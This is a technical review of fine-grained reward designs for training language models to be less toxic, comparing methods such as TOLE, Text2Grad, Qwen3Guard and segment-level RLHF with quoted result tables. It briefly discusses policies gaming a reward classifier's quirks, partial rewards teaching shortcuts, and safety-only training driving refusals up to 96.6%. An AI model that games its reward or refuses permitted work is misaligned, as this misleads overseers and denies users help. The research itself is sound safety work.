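rₜ = σ( P(c | y₍₁…ₜ₎) − P(c | y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) )

In the example, "idiot" gets a reward of σ(−0.6), or about 0.35, while a token that changes nothing gets 0.5. Every reward is positive, but the insult still becomes less likely on average because its alternatives get larger rewards and the probabilities must add up to 1.

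RED uses almost the same subtraction but trains with PPO, which also credits a token with later rewards. TOLE's update credits each token only with its own reward, which removes the noise from the rest of the text. But it doesn't penalize "The driver is an" for the insult that follows unless the classifier's score has already dropped before the insult.

### Why TOLE adds noise to its rewards

A policy trained on exact classifier scores can learn the classifier's quirks, for example by repeating a few phrases that happen to score well. TOLE blurs the scores to prevent this. Each round of training has four steps:

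1. **Sample.** The policy continues a batch of prompts. The program calculates a reward for every token and stores it in a pool, where it stays for a fixed number of rounds.
2. **Quantise.** The program divides the range of rewards in the pool into intervals that each hold about the same number of tokens.
3. **Add noise.** It moves each reward by a random amount but keeps it within its interval.
4. **Update.** It adjusts the probability of each token according to the blurred reward. A KL penalty and a bonus for varied token choices also apply.

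If one interval runs from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward for "idiot" might become 0.31 or 0.44. Both are below a harmless token's reward of 0.5, so the policy still learns which token is better, but it can't learn much from small differences within an interval.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from an experiment on positive and negative sentiment. When Li and colleagues used the raw scores, the model produced the target sentiment less often and its text became less varied. When they added noise but didn't use intervals, the results depended heavily on the amount of noise. The number of intervals made little difference to the final result, though training was slightly faster with five or seven than with three or nine.

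The sentiment experiment also includes the fairest test of token-level rewards, comparing TOLE with a version that gives the whole output one score but otherwise treats rewards the same way. That version learned much more slowly.

### Does TOLE reduce toxicity?

TOLE lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 large more than PPO or Quark did, both on RealToxicityPrompts and on prompts for creative writing that played no part in training:

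| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.572 |
| PPO | 0.288 | 13.0% | 18.22 | 0.291 |
| Quark | 0.237 | 11.8% | 17.23 | 0.268 |
| TOLE | 0.206 | 10.5% | 15.45 | 0.223 |

TOLE's advantage over Quark is modest, particularly in the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation. TOLE also differs from the other two methods in more than its rewards. It trains a small add-on that steers GPT-2 and leaves GPT-2's parameters unchanged, which may help keep the text fluent. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from token-level rewards. The scores also don't show whether TOLE is better than RELC, because PPO has a toxicity of 0.288 in one paper and 0.218 in the other.

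TOLE's evaluation is less circular than those of RELC and Wu and colleagues because its reward and test scores came from different models. Li and colleagues trained the reward classifier on 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments from a Kaggle competition, then used Perspective to score the test outputs. The two models may still make some of the same mistakes, since the comments probably came from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

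Five students also rated the outputs for politeness and respect on a scale from 0 to 10. TOLE averaged 8.2, Quark 7.9 and GeDi 7.5. The students saw no outputs from PPO, so we can't use the ratings to confirm the larger gap in the table. TOLE and Quark tied on fluency and relevance.

### From written criticism to rewarded spans

RELC's critic lists toxic spans without explaining them. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a short critique, and then quotes the good and poor spans based on that critique. In the bus example, GPT-4o might write that a complaint about lateness turns into a personal insult, then quote "an idiot" as the poor span.

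Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write such critiques and span lists itself. During training, each token in a good span gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and all other tokens get 0. PPO uses these rewards together with the KL penalty.

They tested the method on summarisation, programming and general question answering. None of these tests targets toxicity, but they do show whether a written explanation makes the spans more useful:

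| Task and measure | PPO, whole-output reward | Spans without critiques | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with a reference (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programming, average share of problems solved | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Question answering, AlpacaEval score | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Without the critiques, span-level rewards did worse than ordinary PPO on programming and on AlpacaEval. Badly chosen spans can evidently be worse than none. For toxicity, a written explanation might help a critic identify when a slur is being quoted, but this is untested.

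The spans didn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In question answering, only 46% of the tokens that the Llama model marked as poor were also in GPT-4o's poor spans, and the Llama model found 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a fault matters less than marking the wrong text, because a missed token gets no reward, while a wrongly marked one pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

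They also compared feedback from GPT-4o with feedback from people. Summaries had a ROUGE-L of 0.286 with rewards based on human feedback and 0.291 with GPT-4o's critiques, so GPT-4o was about as good a source of feedback as people for this task. It was also far cheaper. Its annotations for question answering cost about $0.0036 per answer, whereas Wu and colleagues paid people about $1.65 per question. Toxicity may be harder, because readers disagree about what is offensive and a single model would apply one standard to everyone.

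### Classifiers that score every token for harm

Companies that run chatbots want to stop a harmful answer before the user has read all of it. This has led to streaming classifiers, which check the text for harm after every token. They detect instructions for violence or crime as well as insults and hate speech, so they cover a broader range of harm than toxicity.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a classifier that labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. To create its training labels, the team looked for the token at which each known harmful answer became harmful. Several language models continued the answer from each token, and a classifier that rates whole answers judged the results. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large language model also judged the text up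 to that point to be unsafe. That token and all later ones received the label of the whole answer.

The second condition exists because a harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer. If most continuations of "The driver is an" are insulting, the first condition alone would flag the word "an". Waiting for the insult makes sense when the goal is to stop an answer early, but the share of bad continuations is itself useful for training, since it is close to what PPO's value model is trained to estimate.

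The Qwen team tested the classifier on 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the first token the classifier flagged was in that sentence. The team asked people to mark sentences because annotators rarely agree on individual tokens.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a similar classifier with simpler labels. A language model marked the harmful sentences in about 29,000 answers, and a program then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. The classifier read only 18% of the tokens on average, but judged answers about as well as one that reads the complete text. However, the training labels would be a poor guide to which word is at fault. In "The driver is an idiot", the program would label "driver" as harmful as well as "idiot".

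When Li and colleagues applied a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete answers to partial ones, its average F1 fell from 92.75 to 78.60, mostly because it flagged harmless answers. Yet TOLE worked about as well with an ordinary classifier as with one trained on partial texts. This may be because the classifiers are used differently. A classifier that stops answers checks the text after every token, so a few false alarms can end a harmless answer. When a classifier supplies TOLE's reward, a false alarm affects one token in one output, and such errors may average out over training. TOLE's outputs were also much shorter, which may be another reason.

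### Has a streaming classifier served as a training reward?

Li and colleagues used theirs as a training signal in direct preference optimisation (DPO), not as a reward in reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO makes the whole rejected answer less likely, while their version gives more weight to tokens with higher harm scores. GPT-4.1 rated the resulting model's answers as less harmful than those from ordinary DPO and about as helpful. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

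Reinforcement learning for safety has often scored only whole answers. The Qwen team's reward comes from a version of the classifier that reads complete answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a harmfulness score from a moderation API, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the probability that a classifier assigns to "safe" for the complete answer. It is unclear whether anyone has used a new streaming classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning. TOLE comes closest, but it uses an ordinary classifier instead of a streaming one.

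Token-level rewards are also used in code generation. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) gives extra rewards to the few tokens that make a program secure, because those tokens would barely affect a score for the whole program. If the program contains a vulnerability, however, the method penalizes the entire code segment.

A streaming classifier's labels would need to be converted before use. The Qwen team's scheme labels every token after the turning point unsafe, so penalizing each unsafe token would also punish a harmless later sentence like "We got home by nine." It would punish an early insult more than a late one. Basing the reward on the change in the unsafe probability, as TOLE does, would penalize only "idiot."

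*SafeLLM* (2025) finds harmful tokens by removing each token in turn and measuring how far the toxicity score falls. It uses this measurement to make a model unlearn harmful content, but the same measurement could serve as a reward. Unlike TOLE's reward, it takes into account the text that follows each token. However, it works poorly on repeated insults. If a text contains two insults and either one is enough for a high score, removing one barely changes the score, so the method attributes little of the toxicity to either.

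A harm score also needs to be paired with something that discourages refusal, however precisely it locates the harmful text. When the Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model only to produce safe answers, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and a separate classifier still judged 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. Using a streaming classifier as the only reward would probably have the same effect as training only for safety, because a polite refusal contains no unsafe tokens.

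## How long should a rewarded span be?

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies only the length of the rewarded span while training a model to be less toxic. The best comparisons come from instruction following, where a judge compares a chatbot's answers to general requests with another model's. Segments of about ten tokens did best in one such study, and a mix of sentence and token rewards did best in another, both by fairly small margins.

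Some of this should carry over to toxicity, because PPO works the same way whatever the reward measures. It still has to assign credit for a late reward to an early word, and the policy still learns to write more spans if extra spans increase the total reward. The meaning of a span's score carries over less well, because it can be hard to tell whether half an answer will turn out to be useful, whereas an insult is usually recognisable once the model has written it. Very short units may therefore suit toxicity better than helpfulness, and the token-level results from TOLE are consistent with that.

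### Cutting text where the model is uncertain

Yin and colleagues learn a reward for each short segment from ordinary comparisons of whole answers, so nobody has to label a segment. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the text. The starting model reads the answer, and at each position the program calculates the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and log k when k tokens are equally likely. A new segment starts wherever entropy exceeds 1.75, roughly the uncertainty of six equally likely tokens.
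2. Learn the rewards. A reward model gives each segment a number, and the average of these numbers is the answer's score. Training uses the same pairwise loss as ordinary RLHF, applied to the two averages.
3. Normalise by position. Segment j of n has position p = j/n. From 60,000 sampled comparisons, the researchers fit the typical reward at each position as a·log p + b, and its standard deviation in the same way. They subtract the first from each segment's reward and divide by the second.
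4. Spread the reward. Each token in a segment gets an equal share, and PPO trains on these token rewards.

The first step assumes that the end of a phrase is easier to predict from its beginning than the start of a new phrase is from the text before it. In the bus example, the model might be uncertain after "again." and after "The driver is an". The insult "idiot." would then form its own segment, and a normalised reward of −1.2 would give −0.6 to each of its two tokens.

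The cutoff of 1.75 would need retuning for a toxicity experiment with GPT-2. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, outputs from GPT-2 before further training had a perplexity of 9.58, or an average surprise of about 2.26 per token. That average is already above the cutoff, so GPT-2's text would probably be split into pieces of one or two tokens.

Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine segment scores. Suppose a clean segment scores 1 and an insult scores −5. One insult lowers the average to −1 in a three-segment answer, but only to 0.4 in a ten-segment answer. Yin and colleagues chose averaging after looking at their data, and they say other datasets may need a different method. For toxicity, the lowest segment score is probably a better summary, since one slur can make a long text toxic.

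### Which unit did best?

Yin and colleagues compared four units on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Each unit had its own reward model. The main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge model decides whether the trained model's answer beats a fixed reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

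| Unit of reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Whole output | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, so the differences between whole outputs, sentences and tokens are too small to rank them. The lead for segments is more convincing because it recurs with other models. On Phi-3.1-mini, the win rates were 19.39% for whole outputs, 22.48% for tokens and 26.19% for segments. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they were 21.20% for whole outputs, 23.84% for tokens and 25.11% for segments. Yin and colleagues didn't test sentences on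 either model.

The advantage of segments over sentences in the table may come more from where the cuts fall than from how far apart they are. The lengths don't support the conclusion that sentences are too long. The "sentence" version also cuts at commas, colons and semicolons, so many of its units are really clauses, and the sentences in the bus example have six tokens each. The entropy cutoffs that worked well, from 1.75 to 2.25, gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average. Yin and colleagues describe this as about 3 to 7 words, but at three quarters of a word per token it is about 8 to 16, roughly the length of a clause or a short sentence. A lower cutoff of 1.5 made shorter segments and did worse.

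Later work on mathematical reasoning has used similar cuts. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) starts a segment when the model samples a token to which it gave low probability, and *SHAPE* (2026) goes back to entropy on the grounds that uncertainty is a better sign of a branching point. The two rules can differ on an insult. If the model gave "angel" nearly all the probability but sampled "idiot", entropy is low and the entropy rule makes no cut, while the probability rule cuts just before the insult.

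### Does the reward need normalising by position?

In instruction following, normalisation made a large difference. Without it, the segment method's length-controlled win rate fell from 31.05% to 19.64%, barely above the untrained model. Using one mean and standard deviation for all segments was worse, at 17.34%, and using the statistics of final segments gave 20.30%. All three alternatives also produced longer answers.

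Yin and colleagues trace the problem to the way answers begin. Opening phrases such as greetings carry little information and get low rewards. These rewards are normal for openings but below the average for all segments, so training that compares every segment with that average discourages such phrases and produces what the paper calls an "impolite LM".

Normalisation probably also removes an incentive to write longer answers. The reward model learns from averages, but PPO maximises a sum, so it would favour longer answers if a typical segment's reward were positive. After normalisation, that reward is about zero.

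Sentence-level toxicity rewards have less need for position-aware normalisation. When the reward is the change in Perspective's score, a harmless sentence earns about zero wherever it appears. Normalising by position could also do harm, because a rise in the score and an equal fall later in the text would no longer cancel. If the standard deviation were 0.1 for opening sentences and 0.2 for closing ones, the same insult would receive twice the penalty at the start of a text as at the end. Dividing every reward by the same number avoids this problem.

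### Where in the span should the reward go?

Yin and colleagues compared an even split with two other ways of placing a segment's reward:

| Placement | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 25.98% | 34.53% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Full reward repeated on every token | 26.34% | 23.48% | 1,795 | 23.0% |
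| Split evenly | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

Repeating a segment's reward on every token multiplies the total by the segment's length, which changes the training objective. Splitting the reward evenly across the tokens and putting it all on the last token both keep the total the same. The even split scores higher on the length-controlled measure. Putting it all on the last token ties on raw win rate and scores higher on Arena-Hard, but produces longer answers. The choice between these two depends on how undesirable the extra length is.

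Splitting a toxicity penalty evenly across a span weakens its effect on an insult that comes late in the span, because PPO credits a token only with rewards at its own position or later. If the −0.65 for "The driver is an idiot." is divided among six tokens, each gets about −0.11. Only the shares on "idiot" and the full stop, −0.22 in total, count against "idiot", and the remaining −0.43 counts against the words before it. When the whole penalty is on the full stop, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, all of it counts against "idiot". The problem shrinks with shorter spans and disappears if the span starts with the insult.

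### Can a scorer built for whole texts judge unfinished ones?

Yin and colleagues also rewarded segments using the ordinary reward model, which was trained on complete answers. The length-controlled win rate fell to 14.39%, below the untrained model's 18.89%, and answers shrank to 691 characters. This suggests that sentence-level toxicity rewards could have a similar problem, because they rely on a classifier built for whole comments.

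Other researchers disagree about how well such reward models handle partial text. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracked the scores of answers sentence by sentence and found them "chaotic and not accurate", with some low-scoring beginnings leading to very good answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that training only on complete texts leaves the scores of unfinished ones arbitrary. It proposes training on beginnings too, assuming that a preferred answer's beginning is better than a rejected answer's.

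*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that ordinary reward models stay accurate on partial text if it stops at the end of a semantically complete segment. The method uses the language model's uncertainty to find where segments end. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found on 50 prompts that the correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily as the reward model scored more of the answer.

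But Yin and colleagues also cut at points of high uncertainty, and their result was still poor, possibly because they rewarded each segment with its score instead of the change in score. Errors in the scores add up, and if unfinished answers tend to score low, every extra segment would lower the total reward, which would explain the very short answers. RED scored partial text with an ordinary reward model, used the difference between successive scores as the reward, and did better than standard PPO.

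Taking differences limits the effect of scoring errors for toxicity too. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives the first bus sentence 0.30 instead of 0.05. The three rewards become −0.30, −0.40 and +0.10 instead of −0.05, −0.65 and +0.10. The harmless sentence gets too much of the penalty, but the total is still −0.60.

Partial text should also be easier for Perspective to score than for a preference model. "The bus was late again. The driver is an idiot." is an ordinary online comment, even if the model goes on to write a third sentence. It would be a poor answer to a question about bus timetables, and a preference model would have to predict whether the useful part was still to come. The argument is weaker for a text that stops at "The driver is an", which few people would post, and for the first piece of each output in the GPT-2 experiment, because that piece only finishes the prompt's sentence.

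### Longer actions with the reward at the end

A researcher can also lengthen the action and leave the reward on the whole output. In MA-RLHF, Chai and colleagues group tokens into "macro actions", each with one advantage. They tried four grouping rules:

- a fixed number of tokens, five by default;
- random lengths of 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens;
- grammatical phrases of fewer than five tokens, found by a parser;
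- runs of tokens that each lower the perplexity of the text so far.

Grouping the tokens in fives turns the 18 tokens of the bus example into four actions, so the first is three steps from the final reward instead of 17. PPO then assigns credit to fewer decisions. A group's value is the average of its tokens' value estimates.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the method reached ordinary PPO's reward score in about half to three fifths of the training time. The final score rose from 0.84 to 1.41 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 1.90 to 2.47 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Human judges preferred its summaries 74% and 69% of the time. The gains in dialogue were smaller, with human win rates of 52% and 56%. Each human comparison used only 50 prompts.

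No group length was best on every task and measure. On summaries, treating the whole output as one action gave the highest reward score, but GPT-4 preferred groups of five. In dialogue, groups of ten had the highest reward score. Using grammatical phrases instead of fixed-length groups made little difference. On summaries, phrases from the parser and groups of five both had a 78% win rate over PPO, and in dialogue the phrases were slightly ahead, 62% to 58%.

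Part of the gain may come from PPO's decay factor λ, which Chai and colleagues set to 0.95 for both methods. At that value, a reward at the end of a 48-token output keeps only 9% of its weight at the first token. With groups of five tokens, the reward crosses only nine steps and keeps 63%, about as much as ordinary PPO would keep with λ at 0.99. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each method.

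Grouping also keeps each token closer to its old probability. PPO clips the change in a group's combined probability at 20%, so if all five tokens in a group become more likely by the same factor, the incentive to raise their probabilities further ends once each has risen by about 3.7%.

Longer actions don't replace span-level rewards for toxicity. In the bus example, groups of five tokens would put "idiot. We got home" into one action, so the insult and the start of a harmless sentence would get the same advantage. Ending actions at sentence boundaries would avoid this, but the value model would still have to learn which sentence lowered the final score.

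### Are finer rewards less stable?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that very fine-grained rewards can make training unstable when people have judged only whole answers. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on conversations about being helpful and harmless. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the whole answer's score changes, and divides the score among the sentences accordingly. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

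They compared the full method with one version that divides the score only among sentences and another that varies it only among tokens. Early in training, PPO's objective fluctuated less with sentence rewards than with token rewards, though the spread in these measurements was much larger than the difference. Later in training, token rewards also moved the model further from its starting point. They were more prone to instability at high learning rates. Even so, training with token rewards ended with a higher average reward than training with sentence rewards.

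It is unclear whether the sentence or token version is better, because the two judges ranked them differently. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method beat the sentence version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token version by about 49% to 42%, so the token version came closer. With a reward model as judge, the sentence version came slightly closer. Chen and colleagues also tested on RealToxicityPrompts, but they compared the full method with other training methods by pairwise preference, which doesn't show which unit reduces toxicity most.

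Their way of dividing the score would be a poor choice for toxicity, because every sentence gets a positive share. If a mostly good answer scores 0.9 and contains one insult, the insult still gets part of the 0.9, even if its share is smaller than the others. A score-change reward can penalise the insult without affecting the other sentences.

Results on maths problems suggest that a span's exact length matters little once it is short enough. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut solutions to school maths problems after a set number of unlikely tokens and estimated each segment's advantage by sampling nine continuations from each boundary. Cutting after every two unlikely tokens worked slightly better than after every five, and cutting after every 100 worked much worse. Cutting by unlikely tokens also worked better than cutting into equal lengths or at line breaks.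 The method has no intermediate rewards, so these results apply to the length of span that is assigned credit, not the length that is scored.

### Can partial rewards teach the wrong thing?

Rewards for intermediate steps can mislead a model if they don't add up to the real goal. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mathematical reasoning. It lists the intermediate results in a reference solution and rewards a model for reaching them. Suppose there are four intermediate results and a final answer, each worth one point. A solution that reaches all four results but gets the answer wrong earns 4 points, while one that takes a shortcut through a single listed result and gets the answer right earns 2. A model trained on these points may learn to collect intermediate results instead of solving problems.

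Their correction gives full credit for all earlier results once the model reaches the answer, so the shortcut earns 5. Each segment's reward is the increase in points since the previous segment. Like the changes in Perspective's score, these increases telescope, and their sum is highest only when the answer is right. If some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies are therefore the same as with a reward for the answer alone.

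Fu and colleagues tested this on synthetic problems of different lengths with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, cutting each output into four equal chunks:

| Reward | Success, length 8 | Success, length 16 | Success, length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, one total for the whole output | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, separate reward for each chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

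Separate rewards helped on the longer problems but not on the shortest. They should also help more on longer outputs when the goal is to reduce toxicity, but the difference should be smaller. A long maths problem gives almost no reward at first because the model must get every step right, and Fu and colleagues show that the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Most of a language model's outputs are clean before training, so a toxicity reward for the whole output gives some signal from the start.

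The bias is a concern for toxicity rewards that don't telescope, such as RELC's penalties for marked tokens or a bonus for each clean sentence. It can also arise when training combines reducing toxicity with another goal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gave models half a point for each of two constraints they satisfied. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one, while a reward for satisfying both let it learn both. A model that gets separate credit for being polite and for being useful could likewise learn only to be polite.

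### What would a toxicity experiment need to vary?

The cleanest experiment would use one classifier and define every reward as the change in its score, with no discounting. Rewards per token, per ten-token segment, per sentence and per output would then have the same total, up to a constant, and the same best policy, so any difference in results would come from learning. The researchers would have to use the same KL penalty throughout, centre the rewards in the same way, and tune λ for each unit.

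Output length should vary as well. The GPT-2 experiment used 48-token outputs, in which a sentence is not much shorter than the whole output. Outputs of 300 or 400 tokens would show whether the advantage of smaller units grows with length, as the noise argument for locating toxicity predicts. The prompts should provoke both one-word insults and stereotypes that take a whole sentence to express, with separate results for each, because token rewards may work well for insults but badly for stereotypes.

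The experiment could compare entropy-based segments with fixed-length ones of the same average size, to separate the effect of a span's length from the effect of where it ends. It could also repeat the token and segment runs with a classifier trained on unfinished text. If the token runs improved and the sentence runs didn't, the original classifier would be the cause of the problem with small units. Further runs could group tokens into longer actions while leaving the rewards unchanged.

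The results should include the number of classifier calls as well as the number of training outputs. Scoring the GPT-2 experiment's outputs after every token would take up to 9.6 million calls to a service like Perspective. A classifier that scores every token in one pass, as RED's reward model does, would need about the same compute for any span length.

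## Is reinforcement learning needed, and how do other methods compare?

A model can learn from marked spans without reinforcement learning, and it can also become less toxic without marked spans. The main advantage of reinforcement learning is that it scores the text the model currently writes, including any new mistakes. Most alternatives either train the model on a fixed set of examples or leave it unchanged and adjust its output as it writes.

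### Turning disliked spans into preference pairs

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, treat each marked span as a request for a rewrite. They call the result an improvement chain:

1. An annotator reads a model's answer, highlights the spans they like or dislike, and ticks boxes to explain why.
2. The same model rewrites the answer, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. It may also change words outside the span.
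3. Each pair of neighbouring versions becomes a preference pair, with the later version as the preferred one.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

DPO's loss for a pair, leaving out the prompt, is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

and each logarithm is a sum over tokens. Suppose a rewrite of the bus example replaces "an idiot" with "running late". The first nine tokens are the same in both versions, so their terms cancel. The last seven are the same words after slightly different text, so their terms nearly cancel. What remains is mostly "an idiot" against "running late". The pair therefore locates the fault much as a span-level reward would, even though the preference applies to whole answers.

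Pairs this similar can also make DPO fail. Its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two versions, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues saw training collapse in some DPO runs on neighbouring versions. They tried four losses for each kind of data and kept the one that did best on validation prompts. APO-down, a loss related to DPO that suits similar pairs, did best for all the rewritten data.

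The dataset is small. Annotators marked 277 answers by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. They disliked 1,303 spans and liked 145. Judges then compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
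|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites only, as examples to imitate | | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The human-judged gap between ordinary comparisons and the full set of neighbouring versions is 169 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (win rates of 51% to 81%), because people made only 263 comparisons. The gap between neighbouring versions and original–final pairs is not significant, so splitting the rewrite into steps may add nothing.

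It is also unclear how much the human marks contributed, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on rewrites that Llama made without them. Such rewrites would probably improve the answers somewhat, and they would cost almost nothing.

Annotators barely agreed on exact spans, but they agreed moderately on which of two answers was better (a kappa of 0.47). The disagreement about spans matters less here than it would for a reward model, because each chain follows one person's marks and the rewriting model can ignore the exact boundaries. Marking spans also added little time, since marking and comparing two answers took 455 seconds and comparing them alone took 419.

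None of this work tests toxicity. The method looks promising for insults, since "an idiot" is easy to rewrite. But some toxic answers, such as one that endorses a beating, can't be made acceptable without changing their meaning.

### Penalising marked spans directly

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, do without pairs and train on the marked text itself. Their method, Training with Annotations, appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. It uses machine translations in which professional translators had marked each error and rated its severity, and it treats the tokens in three ways:

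- Tokens before the first error get the ordinary training loss, −log p, which makes them more likely.
- Each marked span gets the loss −w log(1 − P), where P is the product of its tokens' probabilities and w is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation.
- Unmarked tokens after the first error get no loss, because a good model would never reach the text that precedes them.

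If someone marks "an idiot" in the bus example, the model learns to imitate tokens 1 to 9 and avoid tokens 10 and 11, and it learns nothing from the rest.

Penalising the span as a unit lets training focus on the toxic word. Suppose the model gives "an" a probability of 0.5 and then "idiot" a probability of 0.1. A separate penalty on each token, −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, would lower the token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to p, so it would push "an" down five times as hard as "idiot". The span penalty lowers each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so it pushes "idiot" down nearly twice as hard as "an".

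The penalty's push on each token is also proportional to P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of the whole span, so it is usually weaker for long spans. If a span has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, P is about 0.001 and the penalty has almost no effect. The penalty would suit one-word insults better than stereotypes that take a whole sentence.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned translation models with 602 million parameters on about 28,000 marked English–German translations and 31,000 Chinese–English ones. Errors covered 11% and 13.6% of the tokens, similar to the toxic share of a toxic comment. The table shows an automatic error score, where lower is better:

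| Training data and method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| Marked translations, imitate everything | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Marked translations, DPO | 3.792 | 4.072 |
| Marked translations, Training with Annotations | 2.944 | 4.091 |
| With human translations added, imitate only error-free texts | 2.950 | 4.004 |
| With human translations added, penalise whole faulty texts | 3.158 | 3.993 |
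| With human translations added, Training with Annotations | 2.882 | 3.965 |

Training with Annotations clearly performed best for German. For Chinese, DPO had a similar error score but scored much lower on a second quality measure (0.113 against 0.277, where higher is better). The second measure is useful because developers had trained the first partly on the same marked translations.

The version that penalises whole texts is a weak baseline for testing whether spans help. A complete translation of about 40 tokens has a probability close to zero, so penalising it probably had very little effect. The model that imitated only error-free texts is a stronger baseline, and the gain over it was small, though statistically significant for German.

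Ignoring the text after an error accounted for much of the benefit for German, cutting the error score from 3.325 to 2.944, but made no difference for Chinese. When the researchers replaced the penalty with one that keeps lowering a span's probability however unlikely the span becomes, the scores worsened to 3.477 for German and 4.730 for Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this approach avoids a weakness of reinforcement learning, which needs a model to mark errors in new outputs. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark errors in their model's translations, its marks had an F1 of only 19 out of 100 against human annotations. But they didn't train a model with those marks, and Text2Grad's results suggest that fairly inaccurate spans can still help. The argument is also weaker for toxicity, since Perspective and similar classifiers can score new outputs reasonably well.

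### Finding the rare bad outputs

Span-level rewards identify which part of an output is toxic, but they only help if the model produces toxic outputs during training. Suppose a model writes a slur in one output in 10,000. A run of 200,000 episodes, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would contain about 20 such outputs. A more precise reward makes each of these outputs more informative but doesn't increase their number.

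Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, keeps the ordinary whole-output reward. The second model learns to imitate the distribution

q(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( −τ R(x, y) )

which favours outputs that have a low reward but that the policy might still write. The setting τ controls how strongly it favours them. If the slur's reward is 10 lower than that of other outputs and τ is 1, the slur's share rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 69%. Training then lowers the policy's probability of these samples directly, alongside the usual reinforcement learning update.

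In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to continue "This man is a" with two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability that one contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, which shows that rare failures can have little effect on the average.

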